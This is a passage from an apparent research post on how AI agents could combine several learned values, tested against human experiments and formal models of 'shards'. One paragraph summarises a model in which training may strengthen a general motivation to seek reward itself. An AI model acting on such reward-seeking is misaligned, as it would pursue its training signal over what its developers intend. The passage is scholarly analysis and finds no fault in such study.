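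Participants usually succeeded. In one experiment, simulated agents that relied on successor features succeeded in about 8 per cent of attempts, and agents whose value function took the goal as an input never succeeded. Participants still relied on what they knew. When a 55-step shortcut opened up, they followed part of a familiar 61-step route 63 per cent of the time. In a larger world modelled on the game Minecraft, the figure was 67 per cent, whether or not they had known in advance which object they would need.

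Carvalho and colleagues propose that people engage in "multitask preplay", in which they use experience with one goal to imagine pursuing other nearby goals, and store the results for later. This would explain why participants made their first move sooner from a familiar place 56 steps from the goal than from an unfamiliar place 44 steps away. If they had planned the whole route on the spot, they should have started the shorter route sooner.

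The model fits the amount of reuse less well. People reused the old route 63 per cent of the time despite the shortcut, whereas the model predicted 99.5 per cent. A planner that searched for a route on the spot came closer, reusing the old route 39 per cent of the time. Perhaps people sometimes plan and sometimes rely on stored results. The researchers describe their evidence as indirect and say that, in some of the experiments, people may have avoided unfamiliar paths because they seemed risky.

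### Two goals at once

In all these tasks, participants pursued one goal at a time or a single total profit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, studied people with several goals at once. In virtual reality, 25 people crossed a room while following a path, collecting targets, avoiding obstacles, or doing all three. The model gives each object a value of

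$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i\, \gamma_i^{\,d_i(s,a)}$$

where *r*_i is the reward for that kind of object, γ_i is its discount factor and *d*_i is the distance to it after the step. It then adds the values for all the objects. Each value assumes that the person will walk straight to that object, so this is the rule of summing separately optimal values.

The model predicted people's paths fairly well. The researchers estimated the rewards for targets and obstacles from walks with two goals, and these estimates closely matched those from walks with all three. Targets' share of the total reward was 0.177 in the two-goal walks and 0.180 in the three-goal walks. In the three-goal walks, the model's predicted direction was off by an average of 28 degrees, compared with 51 degrees for a standard model that didn't separate the goals.

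This is the best evidence here that people add values, but it doesn't show that they make the optimism error. The standard model had to approximate a very large problem from little data, so its poor result doesn't rule out joint planning. The summing model included only 16 directions of movement, so it couldn't predict that anyone would stand still. Targets also vanished on contact, and collecting one rarely meant giving up another for good, so people in the room never faced a choice like the one at the market.

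Walkers also gave obstacles some weight when the instructions made them irrelevant. Sharp, Russek and colleagues found a similar persistence in 192 people who played an online game (*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, 2022). Each of two actions could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On some trials gold earned a point and black was worth nothing, and on others black cost a point and gold was worth nothing. The current values stayed on the screen while people chose.

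Participants often kept avoiding black when it was harmless. The best model of their choices combined three strategies: following the current values, repeating whatever had recently paid off, and pursuing both goals regardless of the instructions. People used the last strategy more for avoiding punishment than for seeking reward. In terms of gates, the weight on avoiding punishment didn't fall to zero when it should have. Sharp and colleagues suggest that continuing to avoid punishment saves effort. In their simulations, an agent that never stopped avoiding black escaped as many punishments as a fully flexible one, but earned less reward.

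Behaviour that looks like a compromise between two plans may not come from averaging them, as research on arm movements suggests. When people must start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, they often aim between them, as if averaging two plans. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, trained 16 people to resist a sideways force when reaching for a left or right target, and the opposite force when reaching for the centre. Averaging the left and right plans would have produced the wrong force for a movement down the middle. The participants' forces were closer to the correct one, which suggests that they had made a single plan for the situation.

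*Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals* (Wong and Haith, 2017) also found that people aimed between targets only at speeds where doing so improved their performance. *Different planning policies for the initial movement velocity* (2022) treats the question as open. In any case, the participants had one goal and didn't know where it was, which is different from having two goals.

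### From gem prices to values

The gem prices resemble the weights in an option keyboard, which work as instructions while the real objective stays the same. Participants wanted profit throughout and did not need to value any gem for its own sake. The prices also gave them an exact exchange rate between the gems. A person torn between honesty and loyalty has no such rate, and may refuse to trade one for the other at all.

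Points and money are also a narrow sample of what people find rewarding. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* points out that people often enjoy activities that bring no external incentives, or even give up such incentives to do them, and can value reaching a goal they have never associated with any reward. The walking experiment comes closer to everyday motives because participants were not paid for collecting targets or avoiding obstacles. But instructions and sounds still set the priorities, and walkers who hit a virtual obstacle only heard a buzz.

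These experiments therefore support the idea that people reuse successful policies over minutes or hours when they know what each outcome is currently worth. They provide little evidence about values that formed over years, or about moral conflict. Even for short tasks, none of them included the choice that best distinguishes the rules. A version of the market would include it if people first learned about apples and books separately.

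## How well these results fit the idea of shards

Whether the rules for combining values can describe shards depends on how shards are defined. In a community reference entry, Udell and Noosphere89 define them as context-activated computations in a biological or artificial neural network that steer behaviour. This definition does not require a shard to estimate value.

In their original essay, Pope and Turner explain how shards form with the example of a baby and a pouch of juice. At first the baby only has a reflex to grab juice it can see. Later, when it has a rough model of the room, it happens to turn round and finds juice behind it. Because the turn came just before the rewarding drink, reinforcement makes the baby more likely to turn round whenever its model places juice behind it. Many such episodes tie the shard to juice as an object in the world, not only to the sight of it. Eventually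 the baby makes crude plans, choosing a movement because it expects the movement to bring juice into view.

The baby also develops other shards, such as one for playing with adults. A baby who turned to the juice, then to a friendly adult, then back to the juice would get neither, so reinforcement should gradually eliminate this dithering. Pope and Turner describe the process of settling on one plan as bidding. An active juice-shard fires in ways that made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. This defines a bid by its past effect on choices rather than by a forecast of reward.

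Nobody yet has a procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. It is unclear how sophisticated shards are. Pope and Turner guessed that most of them optimise about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat, whereas Udell and Noosphere89 allow for shards that can negotiate with one another. Such negotiation might explain why people act against their own better judgement.

### Five requirements

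A formal model of such an agent should contain several distinct influences. Context should activate them, and the active ones should steer a planner together. The model should predict what the agent does when these influences conflict. It should also let a single training process form all of them, because a baby learns about juice and about adults through the same process. The table shows how well each of the three ways of combining values meets these requirements.

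| Requirement | Adding optimal values | GPI | Boolean composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several distinct influences | Met: each component has its own value for every action | Met: the agent keeps several policies and a weight for each feature | Barely met: components only list acceptable endings and share all their routes |
| Activation by context | Met if a gate multiplies each value, but the values assume that the gates stay fixed | Met through the weight vector, but the guarantee assumes fixed weights | Not met: a person or a skill machine supplies the formula |
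| Joint steering of a planner | Partly met: totals can rank plans, but they promise incompatible futures | Partly met: the scores are attainable, but each assumes that one old policy takes over | Partly met: the agent picks one ending and heads for it, with no trade-offs on the way |
| Definite predictions under conflict | Met once the units are fixed: it can stall, compromise or let one component dominate | Met: it does at least as well as the best old policy | Met: it takes an ending that satisfies the formula, or the cheapest ending if none does |
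| One training process | Partly met: components can share experience, but each needs its own reward | Partly met: one agent can learn all the policies, but it needs features and several past tasks | Partly met: one learner can find every route, but each task needs its own labels |

None of the three methods meets every requirement. Boolean composition fits worst because its components don't favor any outcome. Addition and GPI fit better, and fall short mainly in how their components form.

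### Activation strengths and bids

Weight vectors can serve as activation strengths. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* gives its doughnut shard a bidding power of 10 if there is a doughnut in the room, 5 if there is one next door and 1 if there is a mirror. The shard for staying thin gets 1, 1 and 10 for the same conditions. If all three conditions hold, adding these numbers gives the doughnut shard 16 and the thinness shard 12, while multiplying them gives 50 and 10.

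Suppose these are weights on action values, and eating is worth 1 to the doughnut shard and −2 to the other. The total for eating is 16 − 24 = −8 if the powers add and 50 − 20 = 30 if they multiply. One agent leaves the doughnut and the other eats it, so with known values a single choice could rule out one of the rules. (The post also suspects that a second doughnut should add less than the first, which would need a further rule.)

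Shards' bids affect a choice much as action values do. Under a softmax policy, adding to an action's value multiplies its odds. A shard that triples a plan's odds therefore has the same effect as adding about 1.1 to the plan's value at a temperature of 1. If several shards are active together and each multiplies the odds, their contributions to the plan's value add up.

The problem of units recurs in the toy model of *Value Formation*, where each heuristic outputs its activation strength on a shared channel, but the strengths have no common scale. A heuristic whose strength ranges from 30 to 500 always beats one that ranges from 0 to 10. Shard theory's possible answer is that reinforcement adjusts the strengths relative to each other. If an overgrown juice-shard repeatedly keeps the baby from getting other rewards, its influence should shrink without an outside arbitrator.

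But training of that kind would also correct the optimism error. Suppose an agent learned its apple and book values separately and now acts on their sum, while both keep learning from what it does. At the market it waits, and each wait earns nothing and lowers both values for waiting. With a learning rate of a half, the total for waiting drops from 1.8 to below 1 after about a dozen waits, and the agent takes something. Shards learned in separate contexts could therefore stall an agent when they first conflict, but the stalling should fade with practice, much as Pope and Turner expect the baby's dithering to fade.

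### Rewards, contexts and reflexes

The theorems assume that each component's reward is known. A brain with one reinforcement signal has no separate reward for each shard, and many sets of rewards would fit the same behaviour. The reward that formed a shard may also differ from what the shard now promotes. The baby's juice-shard, for example, promotes getting juice rather than increasing the brain's reward signal.

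A researcher could look for contexts in which only one shard is active, such as a room with juice and no adult, and fit a reward to the baby's choices there. This would recover what the shard favours but not its scale, which would have to come from choices in which two shards compete. I see no obstacle in principle, but the method depends on finding contexts that isolate a shard, and these may not exist.

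The theorems also assume that every component is in the same environment and estimates values accurately. GPI's guarantee depends on the largest error in any state, but a shard gets most of its training in its own contexts. Suppose the apple component has learned only from trips to the market and the book component only from trips to the house, and each assigns zero to anything it has not encountered. From the start, the market scores 0.9 and the house 0.63, so the agent goes to the market. There, taking apples scores 1 and waiting scores 0.9, so it takes the apples.

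When each component values unfamiliar places at zero, the attractor disappears, because the book component's values no longer assume that the agent will leave the market with books. The compromise is also lost. An agent placed at the house takes the books for 0.7 and leaves the dinner, because the apple component assigns no value to the apples in it. Zero is only one possible guess about unfamiliar places, and a neural network might generalise better or much worse.

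Gates partly protect the agent from bad value estimates. If a shard is inactive wherever its estimates are poor, its errors add little to the combined value, whose error is at most the sum of each component's error times its gate. But the guarantees about what happens in later states assume fixed weights, and these gates change as the agent moves, so those guarantees don't apply.

Some shards may not estimate values at all. *Broad Picture of Human Values* proposes a planner that tries to satisfy the weighted sum of the shards' preferences, which is close to adding values. But it says many shards are only if-then patterns, or apply only in certain surroundings, so the planner has to interpret them first. For example, the weighted sum depends on whether someone who recoils from spiders treats this as an unwanted reflex or as a real dislike. The game-theoretic proposal avoids this difficulty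 by assuming more sophisticated shards. When a commenter asked whether its shards are reasonably far-sighted maximisers of expected utility, the author basically agreed.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses no scalar values. It proposes that an active goal influences behaviour because the brain completes a pattern that runs from memory and perception to movement. The paper argues that this account is simpler than a theory with rewards, but does not argue that it fits the data better.

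Reflexes can still be included in a sum, because any tendency to act can be written as a number for each action. These numbers contain no information about later steps. An agent with one reflex to grab visible apples and another to grab visible books would take one or the other at the market. It wouldn't stall, because neither reflex favours waiting. The rule for combining bids still applies in this case, but the results about optimism and GPI don't. Learning can blur the distinction, as when the baby's reflex to grab juice grows into a tendency to turn round and look for it.

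There may also be no combined reward by which to judge a shard agent, which matters more for some failures than for others. Waiting forever is a mistake under any positive weights, because it yields no apples or books, while the dinner yields some of both. GPI's choice of the market over the dinner is a mistake only if apples get between 40 and 60 per cent of the total weight. It is therefore an error for an agent that wants both goods about equally, but need not be one for an agent with no settled exchange rate between them.

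### Is every agent made of shards?

Some critics think shard theory is too easy to satisfy, because any policy, even a perfectly rational agent's, can be cut into fragments that apply in particular situations. They see the theory as a new name for the old suspicion that neural networks are bundles of heuristics. Fabien Roger asked whether it adds anything to the comparison between the brain and AlphaGo, the Go program that combined search with a learned value network. He also asked what it predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning and supervised learning do not.

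Other critics argue that shard theory describes simple reflexes at the start of learning and agent-like shards that negotiate at the end, but barely explains the transition. Learned value functions could fill part of that gap, since they estimate future rewards without any bargaining. They don't explain how bargaining would begin, and both adding and GPI use only the components' value estimates, with no negotiation between them.

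Defenders reply that the theory does restrict what to expect, because a shard must come from past reinforcement and respond to particular contexts. Turner has also reported evidence of several situation-dependent influences in a network trained to solve mazes. The game-theoretic proposal suggests how one could test such a claim, using a maze agent with one shard for approaching cheese and another for moving to the upper right corner. The model fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's moves, or if the function is no shorter than a list of every situation and the agent's move in it.

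The claim that an agent is made of shards has some content if the shards must describe its policy more briefly than a list of its choices would. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 rooms, but two shards whose bidding powers add across features need only about 20 numbers. If those numbers predicted the agent's choices in rooms it had not seen, calling it a two-shard agent would be informative. A policy that needed a separate entry for each room could still be divided into fragments, but they would not shorten its description.

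### Formal attempts since 2025

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent subagents as probability distributions over outcomes. The whole agent combines these distributions by the same product rule used for the language models, which amounts to averaging soft values. A subagent's welfare is the expected logarithm of the probability it assigns to the outcome. They ask when every subagent has higher welfare under the group's distribution than under its own.

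They prove that this is impossible for two subagents with only two outcomes, and possible for some groups with three or more outcomes. It is never possible if the group averages the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which is the same as picking one subagent at random and letting it decide.

The dinner example shows how demanding this standard is. At a temperature of 0.1 with equal weights, the group eats dinner 86 per cent of the time and earns an expected combined reward of 1.13, compared with 0.83 if either component chose alone. But the apple component's expected apples fall from 0.67 to 0.56, and the book component's expected books fall by the same amount, so both are worse off by Lee and colleagues' measure. If dinner supplied 0.8 of each good, making it both components' favourite, both would gain. A group meets the standard only if each member does better than it would in sole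 control, which excludes many useful compromises. The measure also covers only one time step at a time, so it can't be used to detect an agent that waits forever because of what its components expect later.

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) models the gates directly. The context, which includes the agent's surroundings and memories, triggers a vector of ten activations, one for each value in Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The action depends on both the context and the activations. The model meets the requirement that context activates values, but its list of values comes from psychology and not from the agent's history of reinforcement. The general formula is also compatible with any rule for resolving conflicts between values.

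In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe an AI's decisions as resulting from cognitive patterns that gain or lose influence during training. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would change the AI's actions in many contexts. Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions expected to bring about a particular result. The model is explicitly about behaviour, and Mallen and Shlegeris do not claim that the network contains separate parts corresponding to these patterns.

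A patchwork of motivations, each applying only in some contexts, could earn the maximum reward in training. Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that a highly fragmented patchwork would last. In an unfamiliar environment, no specialised motivation exists yet, so training strengthens more general ones, such as seeking reward itself. They add that a patchwork might suffice if developers use only a few kinds of reward. *Value Formation* also predicts that values will become more unified, because the planner gradually works out what the heuristics are for and merges their goals. If either account is right, shards may describe an agent partway through training better than they describe the fully trained agent.

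Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers a rival starting point for AI assistants by treating human-like behaviour as the default outcome of training, not something developers have to instil. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* (2026) accepts a stable persona as a good first description of a model, but asks what motivational structure underlies it. Since different structures can produce the same ordinary behaviour, it calls for evidence from inside models and from interventions. It leaves open whether the important division is between components that particular contexts activate and components that persist across all contexts. One goal it suggests is to predict when one drive, such as helpfulness, gives way to another, such as avoiding harm.

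### Telling the agents apart at the market

The market example has boundaries of this kind, in different places for different agents. The table compares an agent that adds separately optimal values, one that applies GPI to the apple and book policies, and one that is optimal for the combined reward. All three start at S with equal weights unless the table gives another condition, and all have learned exact values for the altered problem.

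| Condition | Summed values | GPI | Single objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | Goes to the market and waits forever | Goes to the market and takes one good | Goes to the house and eats dinner |
| Agent starts at the house | Eats dinner | Eats dinner | Eats dinner |
| House stops serving dinner | Goes to the market and waits forever | Goes to the market and takes one good | Goes to the market and takes one good |
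| Market stops selling books | Goes to the house and eats dinner | Goes to the market and takes apples | Goes to the house and eats dinner |
| Apples get *w* times the weight of books, with *w* above 1 | Waits at the market until *w* exceeds 9, then takes apples | Takes apples at the market | Eats dinner until *w* exceeds 1.5, then takes apples at the market |

Eating dinner at the house doesn't distinguish the agents, so a compromise on its own is weak evidence for any of them. Removing the books from the market is more revealing. Although this takes away an option, the summed-value agent's return rises from 0 to 1.08, because the market no longer appears to offer both goods. The GPI agent still goes to the market, and the single-objective agent doesn't go there with or without the books.

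A GPI agent that had already learned the dinner plan would act like the single-objective agent in the original problem, and so would an agent whose components had learned together under its actual policy. An experimenter looking for separate components should therefore train each component on its own goal, then record the agent's first few choices after combining them. Stalling at first and then recovering would fit components that began separately and kept learning, though an agent that never stalls could still have shards.

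None of these conditions tests for gates. To test for them, the experimenter could place the agent at the market, give books a slightly higher weight than apples, and put up a picture of apples that changes no reward. A single-objective agent would still take the books. A GPI agent could switch to apples if the picture slightly increased its apple gate. A summed-value agent with the same gate would keep waiting until the weight on apples was more than nine times the weight on books.
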